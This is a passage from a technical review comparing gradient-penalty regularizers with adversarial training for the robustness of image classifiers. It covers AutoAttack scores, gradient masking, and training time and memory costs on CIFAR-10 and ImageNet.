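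Lin and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked only the test images that all the compared networks classified correctly. The table gives the percentage of these images that each network still classified correctly under attack. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and its targeted form tries to make the network predict a chosen wrong class.

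| Attack | Ordinary training | PGD adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.42 | 53.17 | 77.86 |
| PGD | 8.28 | 24.62 | 74.57 |
| APGD | 0.12 | 42.52 | 57.82 |
| Square Attack | 8.13 | 27.90 | 57.25 |
| Targeted APGD | 0.00 | 28.04 | 19.35 |
| AutoAttack | 86.34 | 87.53 | 86.54 |

DeepDefense is 50 points more accurate than adversarial training under PGD but 9 points less accurate under targeted APGD. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers DeepDefense's accuracy 17 points further than PGD does, so it fails the gradient-free check. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. By that rule, DeepDefense's accuracy is at most 19.35% and the adversarially trained network's is at most 21.63%, its result under another variant of FGSM in the same comparison.

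The AutoAttack row cannot be right. AutoAttack includes targeted APGD, so it cannot leave 86% accuracy when targeted APGD leaves none. The adversarially trained network's results are also odd, since APGD is normally stronger than PGD but left accuracy 18 points higher. Lin and colleagues omit the settings of the individual attacks from their table, which makes these discrepancies hard to trace. After testing an attack that changes a single pixel, they concede that gradient-based regularization probably gives little protection against gradient-free attacks.

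### Masked gradients and weaker robustness

A defence may still improve robustness even if its original evaluation was flawed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examined published defences with attacks designed for each one, states that its aim was to judge the original evaluations, and that some versions of the techniques may well improve robustness. SOAR's accuracy under PGD was badly inflated, for example, but it still had 18.25% accuracy under the logit-difference attack at 8/255, a perturbation size at which ordinary networks have almost none.

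If a network only masks its gradients, its accuracy drops sharply when the evaluator changes the loss function or stops using gradients. If it has real but limited robustness, stronger attacks lower its accuracy a little and then no further, as happened with CURE and the penalized Swin Transformer. These two networks must therefore differ from adversarially trained ones in the actual loss around the images.

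Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured that difference with ELLE's linearity error. On 10,000 ImageNet images, the average error was 0.0036 for the ordinary Swin Transformer, 0.000019 for the penalized one and 0.000008 for the adversarially trained one. The penalty thus reduced the error by more than 99%, but left it over twice as high as adversarial training did. Very close to the clean images, the penalized network had a lower loss than the adversarially trained one, but its loss became the higher of the two on the way to the adversarial images.

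## Robust accuracy and training cost against PGD adversarial training

Published accuracies for sensitivity penalties come from different networks, attacks and years, so comparing them reveals little about which method works better. AutoAttack provides a common test, but only a few penalized networks have been evaluated with it. Croce and Hein ran it on two networks trained with CURE, the curvature penalty, and on one trained with LLR, the local linearity penalty. RobustBench lists two of those three.

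### AutoAttack scores

The table covers CIFAR-10 with l-infinity perturbations of size 8/255. "Reported" is the developers' published accuracy against PGD or a similar attack. All accuracies are in percent.

| Training | Year | Network | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 2018 | ResNet-18 | 80.41 | 36.3 | 33.70 |
| CURE | 2018 | WideResNet-28-10 | 83.11 | 41.4 | 38.50 |
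| Squared l1 gradient penalty, finite differences | 2019 | ResNeXt-34 | 90.98 | 41.31 | no score |
| LLR | 2019 | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.28 | 52.81 | 52.84 |
| SOAR | 2020 | ResNet-10 | 87.95 | 56.06 | at most 18.25 |
| l1 gradient penalty, double backpropagation | 2024 | PreActResNet-18 | 77.74 | 46.66 | 39.60 |
| PGD adversarial training | 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 |
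| FGSM training with random starts | 2020 | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34 | 46.06 | 43.21 |

The scores for SOAR and the 2024 gradient penalty come from their own developers, and the others are independent. SOAR's figure is an upper limit because it comes from only one of AutoAttack's component attacks. Neither Croce and Hein nor RobustBench gives an AutoAttack score for Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty, or for the penalties of Ross and Doshi-Velez, Jakubovitz and Giryes, or Hoffman and colleagues. RobustBench lists the stronger CURE model as a ResNet-18, but its clean and reported accuracies match those of the WideResNet in the original paper.

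AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of the two CURE models by 2.6 and 2.9 points, about as much as for PGD adversarial training (3.0), FGSM training (2.9) and TRADES (3.4), so CURE's original evaluation was no more inflated than theirs. LLR was the only one of 49 models whose score did not fall. Croce and Hein point out that Qin and colleagues had already tested it with 180 PGD runs of 200 steps per image, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, left LLR at 60.01% and the stronger CURE model at 47.69%. Both scores are well above those under gradient-based attacks, so neither model shows the sign of gradient masking in which a gradient-free attack is the more effective one.

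*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2020) did much worse. It trains a network's Jacobian to look like a natural image rather than to be small. Its network had 93.79% clean accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 15.5%, which fell to 0.26% under AutoAttack.

For ImageNet at 4/255, the record is thinner:

| Training | Year | Network | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
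| LLR | 2019 | ResNet-152 | 72.70 | 47.00 | no score |
| l1 gradient penalty | 2024 | Swin-B | 77.78 | | 51.58 |
| PGD adversarial training | 2019 | ResNet-50 | 63.4 | 33.38 | 27.6 |
| PGD adversarial training | 2020 | ResNet-50 | 63.99 | | 34.96 |
| PGD adversarial training, three steps | 2024 | Swin-B | 77.20 | | 56.12 |
| PGD adversarial training | 2023 | Swin-L | 78.53 | | 59.56 |

LLR's 47% robust accuracy is probably too high, because it comes from an untargeted attack. On the one ImageNet network that Croce and Hein attacked at 4/255, changing their logit-ratio attack from untargeted to targeted lowered accuracy from 32.0% to 27.7%. A drop of that size would put LLR near 43%. The adversarially trained ResNet-152, which LLR beat by 7.3 points, would also lose accuracy under a targeted attack, so this estimate is little help in judging which model is more robust.

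### Training objective, network size and extra images

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was a WideResNet-94-16 with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, published in 2024 and trained with 300 million generated images. Another 2024 entry, which modifies that network's activations, scores higher on AutoAttack (75.28%) but ranks lower because an attack adapted to the modification reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. Stronger models may exist outside the leaderboard.

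LLR is the highest-ranked sensitivity penalty on that list, at 69, and CURE is at 87. Neither used extra images. The best entry without extra or generated images has 58.09% robust accuracy, 5.3 points above LLR and 15.6 below the leader, so most of LLR's gap to the leader is unrelated to penalties.

Some entries differ from each other in essentially one respect, which makes it possible to estimate what each ingredient contributes:

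| What changes | What stays the same | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training method, 2017 to 2022 | WideResNet-34-10, no extra images | 44.04 → 58.04 |
| Extra images | WideResNet-70-16, one 2020 paper | 57.14 → 65.87 |
| Network, WideResNet-34-20 to 70-16 | No extra images, the same 2020 paper | 56.82 → 57.14 |
| Network, PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16 | One million generated images, one 2021 paper | 56.66 → 64.20 |

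Better adversarial training added 14 points at a fixed network size, and extra images added nearly nine. A larger network helped a lot with generated images and hardly at all without them, although the comparison without them started from an already large network. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, likewise credits recent records to 50 million additional images on CIFAR-10 and to larger networks on ImageNet.

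Pan and Yao (2026) warn in *FastAT Benchmark* that using hundreds of millions of generated images blurs the line between training and test data, which may make the robustness estimates too optimistic.

Controlling for architecture and training schedule also shrinks LLR's advantage. On the leaderboard, LLR scores 8.8 points higher than the original PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. When Qin and colleagues retrained the PGD baseline on LLR's architecture, with softplus activations and a better learning-rate schedule, LLR's lead fell to 3.0 points under their strongest attack. So about two thirds of the leaderboard difference comes from the network and the schedule.

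On ImageNet, the architecture matters more than the choice between a gradient penalty and adversarial training. The Swin-B trained with a gradient penalty scores 4.5 points lower than the adversarially trained Swin-B, but 16.6 points higher than the better of the two adversarially trained ResNet-50s.

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has no entry that combines a penalty with extra training images, so how much a penalty would gain from them is an open question. I would guess at least as much as adversarial training does, because a penalty flattens the loss at the training images, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that this flatness carries over poorly to new ones.

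### What a training step takes

The table counts passes and gives measured times as multiples of ordinary training on the same hardware, except where it names another baseline.

| Training | Passes per batch | Measured time | Network and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | |
| Gradient penalty, double backpropagation | 4 to 5 | 2.5 | Swin-B, ImageNet |
| Gradient penalty, finite differences | 5 | 2.5 | ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 |
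| Jacobian penalty, one projection | 4 | about 2 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
| CURE | 8 | 5 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
| LLR, 2 inner steps | 10 | a fifth of 30-step PGD training | ResNet-152, ImageNet |
| LLR, 10 inner steps | 26 | none published | |
| FGSM training | 4 | a quarter of seven-step PGD training | CIFAR-10 |
| PGD training, 3 steps | 8 | 3.9 | Swin-B, ImageNet |
| PGD training, 7 steps | 16 | 5.3 to 5.9 | ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 |
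| PGD training, 10 steps | 22 | none published | |

The number of passes roughly predicts training time. By that count, seven-step PGD training should take eight times as long as ordinary training. It took less than six times as long, probably because an attack step needs only the image gradient and can skip the weight gradients. A penalty doesn't save time this way, because its last backward pass has to compute the weight gradient through all the earlier passes.

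Longer PGD attacks take more time but no more memory, because each step can discard its activations before the next one starts. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 runs, one-step training with N-FGSM and multi-step PGD training both peaked at 1.39 GB. GradAlign, which adds double backpropagation to FGSM training, needed 2.01 GB. ELLE, which avoids double backpropagation but sends extra images through the network, needed 2.50 GB. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels, ELLE used 8.85 GB and N-FGSM used 4.56 GB. For a large transformer, such differences can determine whether a batch fits on the available hardware.

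Most large training runs now use mixed precision, doing much of their arithmetic in 16-bit numbers. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took their timings without it, so their finding that the penalty takes 63% as long as three-step PGD training may not hold in a mixed-precision run. Small input gradients can also lose precision in 16-bit numbers. The adversarially trained Swin-B has an average l1 gradient norm of 37.4 over 150,528 colour values, or about 0.00025 per value, which is only four times the smallest number that the common 16-bit format stores at full precision. The usual remedy is to multiply the loss by a large constant, but this also multiplies the input gradient by the constant and a squared penalty by the constant's square, so the code has to divide the constant out before computing the penalty.

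The attack size sets the strength of adversarial training, but a penalty weight has to be tuned. If training with a gradient penalty takes 63% as long as three-step PGD training, a second full run to tune the weight eliminates the saving. LLR has two weights to tune. Teymourian and colleagues tuned the earlier fast methods that did badly on their medical datasets. They found either no setting that worked on PathMNIST or one that caused a large drop in performance on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

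CURE, LLR and the Swin-B runs all phase in their penalty over the first epochs. The Swin-B runs also started from a pretrained classifier, which cut each run from 300 epochs to 100, or from about three weeks to one week on eight V100 GPUs, with both the penalty and adversarial training. The shorter times exclude pretraining.

### One-step training as the rival

The early penalty papers measured their computational savings against adversarial training with seven to thirty steps. Since 2020, the right baseline has been FGSM training, which takes four passes, no more than any penalty in the table, and produces robust networks when it has some protection against catastrophic overfitting. N-FGSM provides that protection by adding noise, which adds almost no computation.

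Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty fast methods in one codebase, with the same network, the same 100-epoch schedule and no extra images. They trained each method three times. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 at 8/255:

| Training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Minutes | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random starts | 77.66 | 43.09 | 32 | 1.39 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 32 | 1.39 |
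| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 | 94 | 2.01 |
| ELLE | 77.78 | 32.46 | 49 | 2.50 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 | 43 | 1.40 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 | 49 | 1.90 |
| PGD training | 85.35 | 44.33 | 116 | 1.30 |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 | 117 | 1.39 |

LIET removes label information from the training of a one-step method, and NuAT adds a penalty on how much the network's outputs change under the attack. Both come within half a point of the best PGD result in well under half the training time.

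Pan and Yao conclude that one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The claim that they surpass it rests mostly on a comparison with PGD training without weight averaging. Averaging the weights during training adds six points to PGD training, which then stays slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET leads by 0.11 points, which is less than the variation between runs. It is fairer to say that one-step methods match PGD training, which is still a strong result at 40% of the training time.

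Linearity penalties do badly in this comparison. GradAlign gains 0.2 points over N-FGSM but takes almost three times as long to train. On Tiny-ImageNet, it took longer than PGD training with weight averaging (35,944 seconds versus 28,573) and was 1.9 points less robust.

ELLE's low average seems to come from one failed run out of three. Its AutoAttack scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, which fits two runs near 47% and one near 3%. The same calculation puts the failed run at about 47% under ten-step PGD and 37% under fifty-step PGD. If these estimates are right, that run's apparent robustness was mostly gradient masking. Pan and Yao's checkpoint selection would not have caught this, because they kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under ten-step PGD, and a network with masked gradients can score well on that test.

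The benchmark doesn't include CURE, LLR or a plain gradient penalty, so comparisons with them rely on results from other papers. CURE is clearly worse than FGSM training with random starts. Its WideResNet has 38.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at eight passes per batch, while FGSM training reached 43.21% with a smaller network and half the passes. LLR's 52.84% is higher than any one-step result in the table, but it comes from a much larger network and a longer inner search than most PGD training uses.

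I would compare the plain gradient penalty and N-FGSM by measuring each against the PGD baseline from its own paper. On CIFAR-10, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalized PreActResNet-18 reached 94% of the robust accuracy of three-step PGD training. N-FGSM reaches 95% of Pan and Yao's best PGD result. Because these ratios come from different training recipes, they suggest only that the two methods are about equally good. The penalty needs four to five passes and N-FGSM needs four.

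So a gradient penalty no longer saves time over the best alternative. What it may still offer is stability, since the Swin-B collapsed under FGSM training but not under the penalty. One-step methods also fail when the attack is large. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), N-FGSM and ten-step PGD training compare as follows on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack:

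| Attack size | N-FGSM (%) | Ten-step PGD training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 22.68 | 23.78 |
| 12/255 | 14.57 | 15.61 |
| 16/255 | 10.30 | 10.93 |
| 32/255 | 0.00 | 4.13 |

N-FGSM also failed on PathMNIST at the usual 8/255, so attack size is not the only trigger. The comparisons above did not include a gradient penalty on these harder datasets, so its stability there has not been shown.

### Why most penalties fall short

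A gradient penalty measures the slope at the centre of the epsilon-ball, so a network can satisfy it by being flat only there. The best evidence that this matters comes from Qin and colleagues, who compared three methods on a WideResNet-40-8 with softplus. CURE, which uses the clean image and one nearby point, did worst under the strongest attack. PGD training came next, and LLR, which searches the ball, did best.

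Adversarial training also depends on how thoroughly it searches the ball. Qin and colleagues measured the largest linearity error in the ball while training with different numbers of PGD steps. It was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. With a short search, the loss can still curve in parts of the ball that the search does not reach. This dependence is a problem for penalties because they were meant to avoid searching the ball.

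A direct test gave a weaker result. Moving the Swin-B's penalty to noisy images gained less than half a percentage point. Either random noise is a poor substitute for a search for adversarial examples, or ten epochs of training were too few.

A gradient penalty accounts for the first-order term of the loss, which is proportional to ε. The main term it leaves out is the second-order one, which is proportional to ε², so doubling the attack size doubles the first term and quadruples the second. On the Swin-B, the accuracy gap to adversarial training nearly tripled from 1/255 to 2/255 and nearly quadrupled from 2/255 to 4/255. This is consistent with the quadratic growth of the omitted term, although the gap is in accuracy rather than loss.

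In the CIFAR-100 table, N-FGSM's gap to PGD training stays near one point up to 16/255 instead of growing in this way, and then the method collapses. I think this is because one-step training evaluates the real loss at the perturbed image, which includes the effect of curvature. Its only possible error is in where it places that image, whereas a penalty extrapolates the loss from the clean image.

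Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, provide a separate test with a different kind of penalty. For the vector z of weighted sums entering a layer, they write the ReLU as

$$\sigma(z)=(I-vv^{\top})\,z$$

where v is a unit vector that depends on z and comes out of the forward pass. Multiplying v back through the weight matrices of the earlier layers gives a direction in input space, one for each hidden layer. The penalty acts on the network's response along these few directions, and it needs no derivative with respect to the input.

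Removing the directions from adversarial perturbations on MNIST cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%. Training with the penalty took as long as 2.8 PGD steps.

The resulting networks matched 40-step PGD training for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's l2 norm, and three-step training up to 2%. Beyond that they fell behind, as expected once perturbations are large enough to switch neurons. For a typical MNIST image, 2% is an l2 distance of about 0.19, an eighth of the 1.58 radius that certified defences use on that dataset. This supports the explanation on one small dataset, and Johnson and Rim do not claim that the range carries over to larger images.

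A penalty needs a large weight to compensate for what it leaves out, but a large weight can make training fail. The most direct test was the activation swap on the ResNet-50, where the ReLU network collapsed at a penalty weight that worked well for the GELU network. Poor optimization can therefore account for most of the gap between penalties and PGD adversarial training in ReLU networks.

It does not explain the remaining 4.5-point gap on the Swin-B, which uses GELU and trained smoothly. Increasing the penalty weight closed less than one point of that gap. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured curvature just beyond the clean images, which suggests that the gap remains because the penalty flattens the loss only at the images themselves. Training the same Swin-B with LLR's penalty, which requires a search, would test this explanation and show how much of the saved time the search uses.
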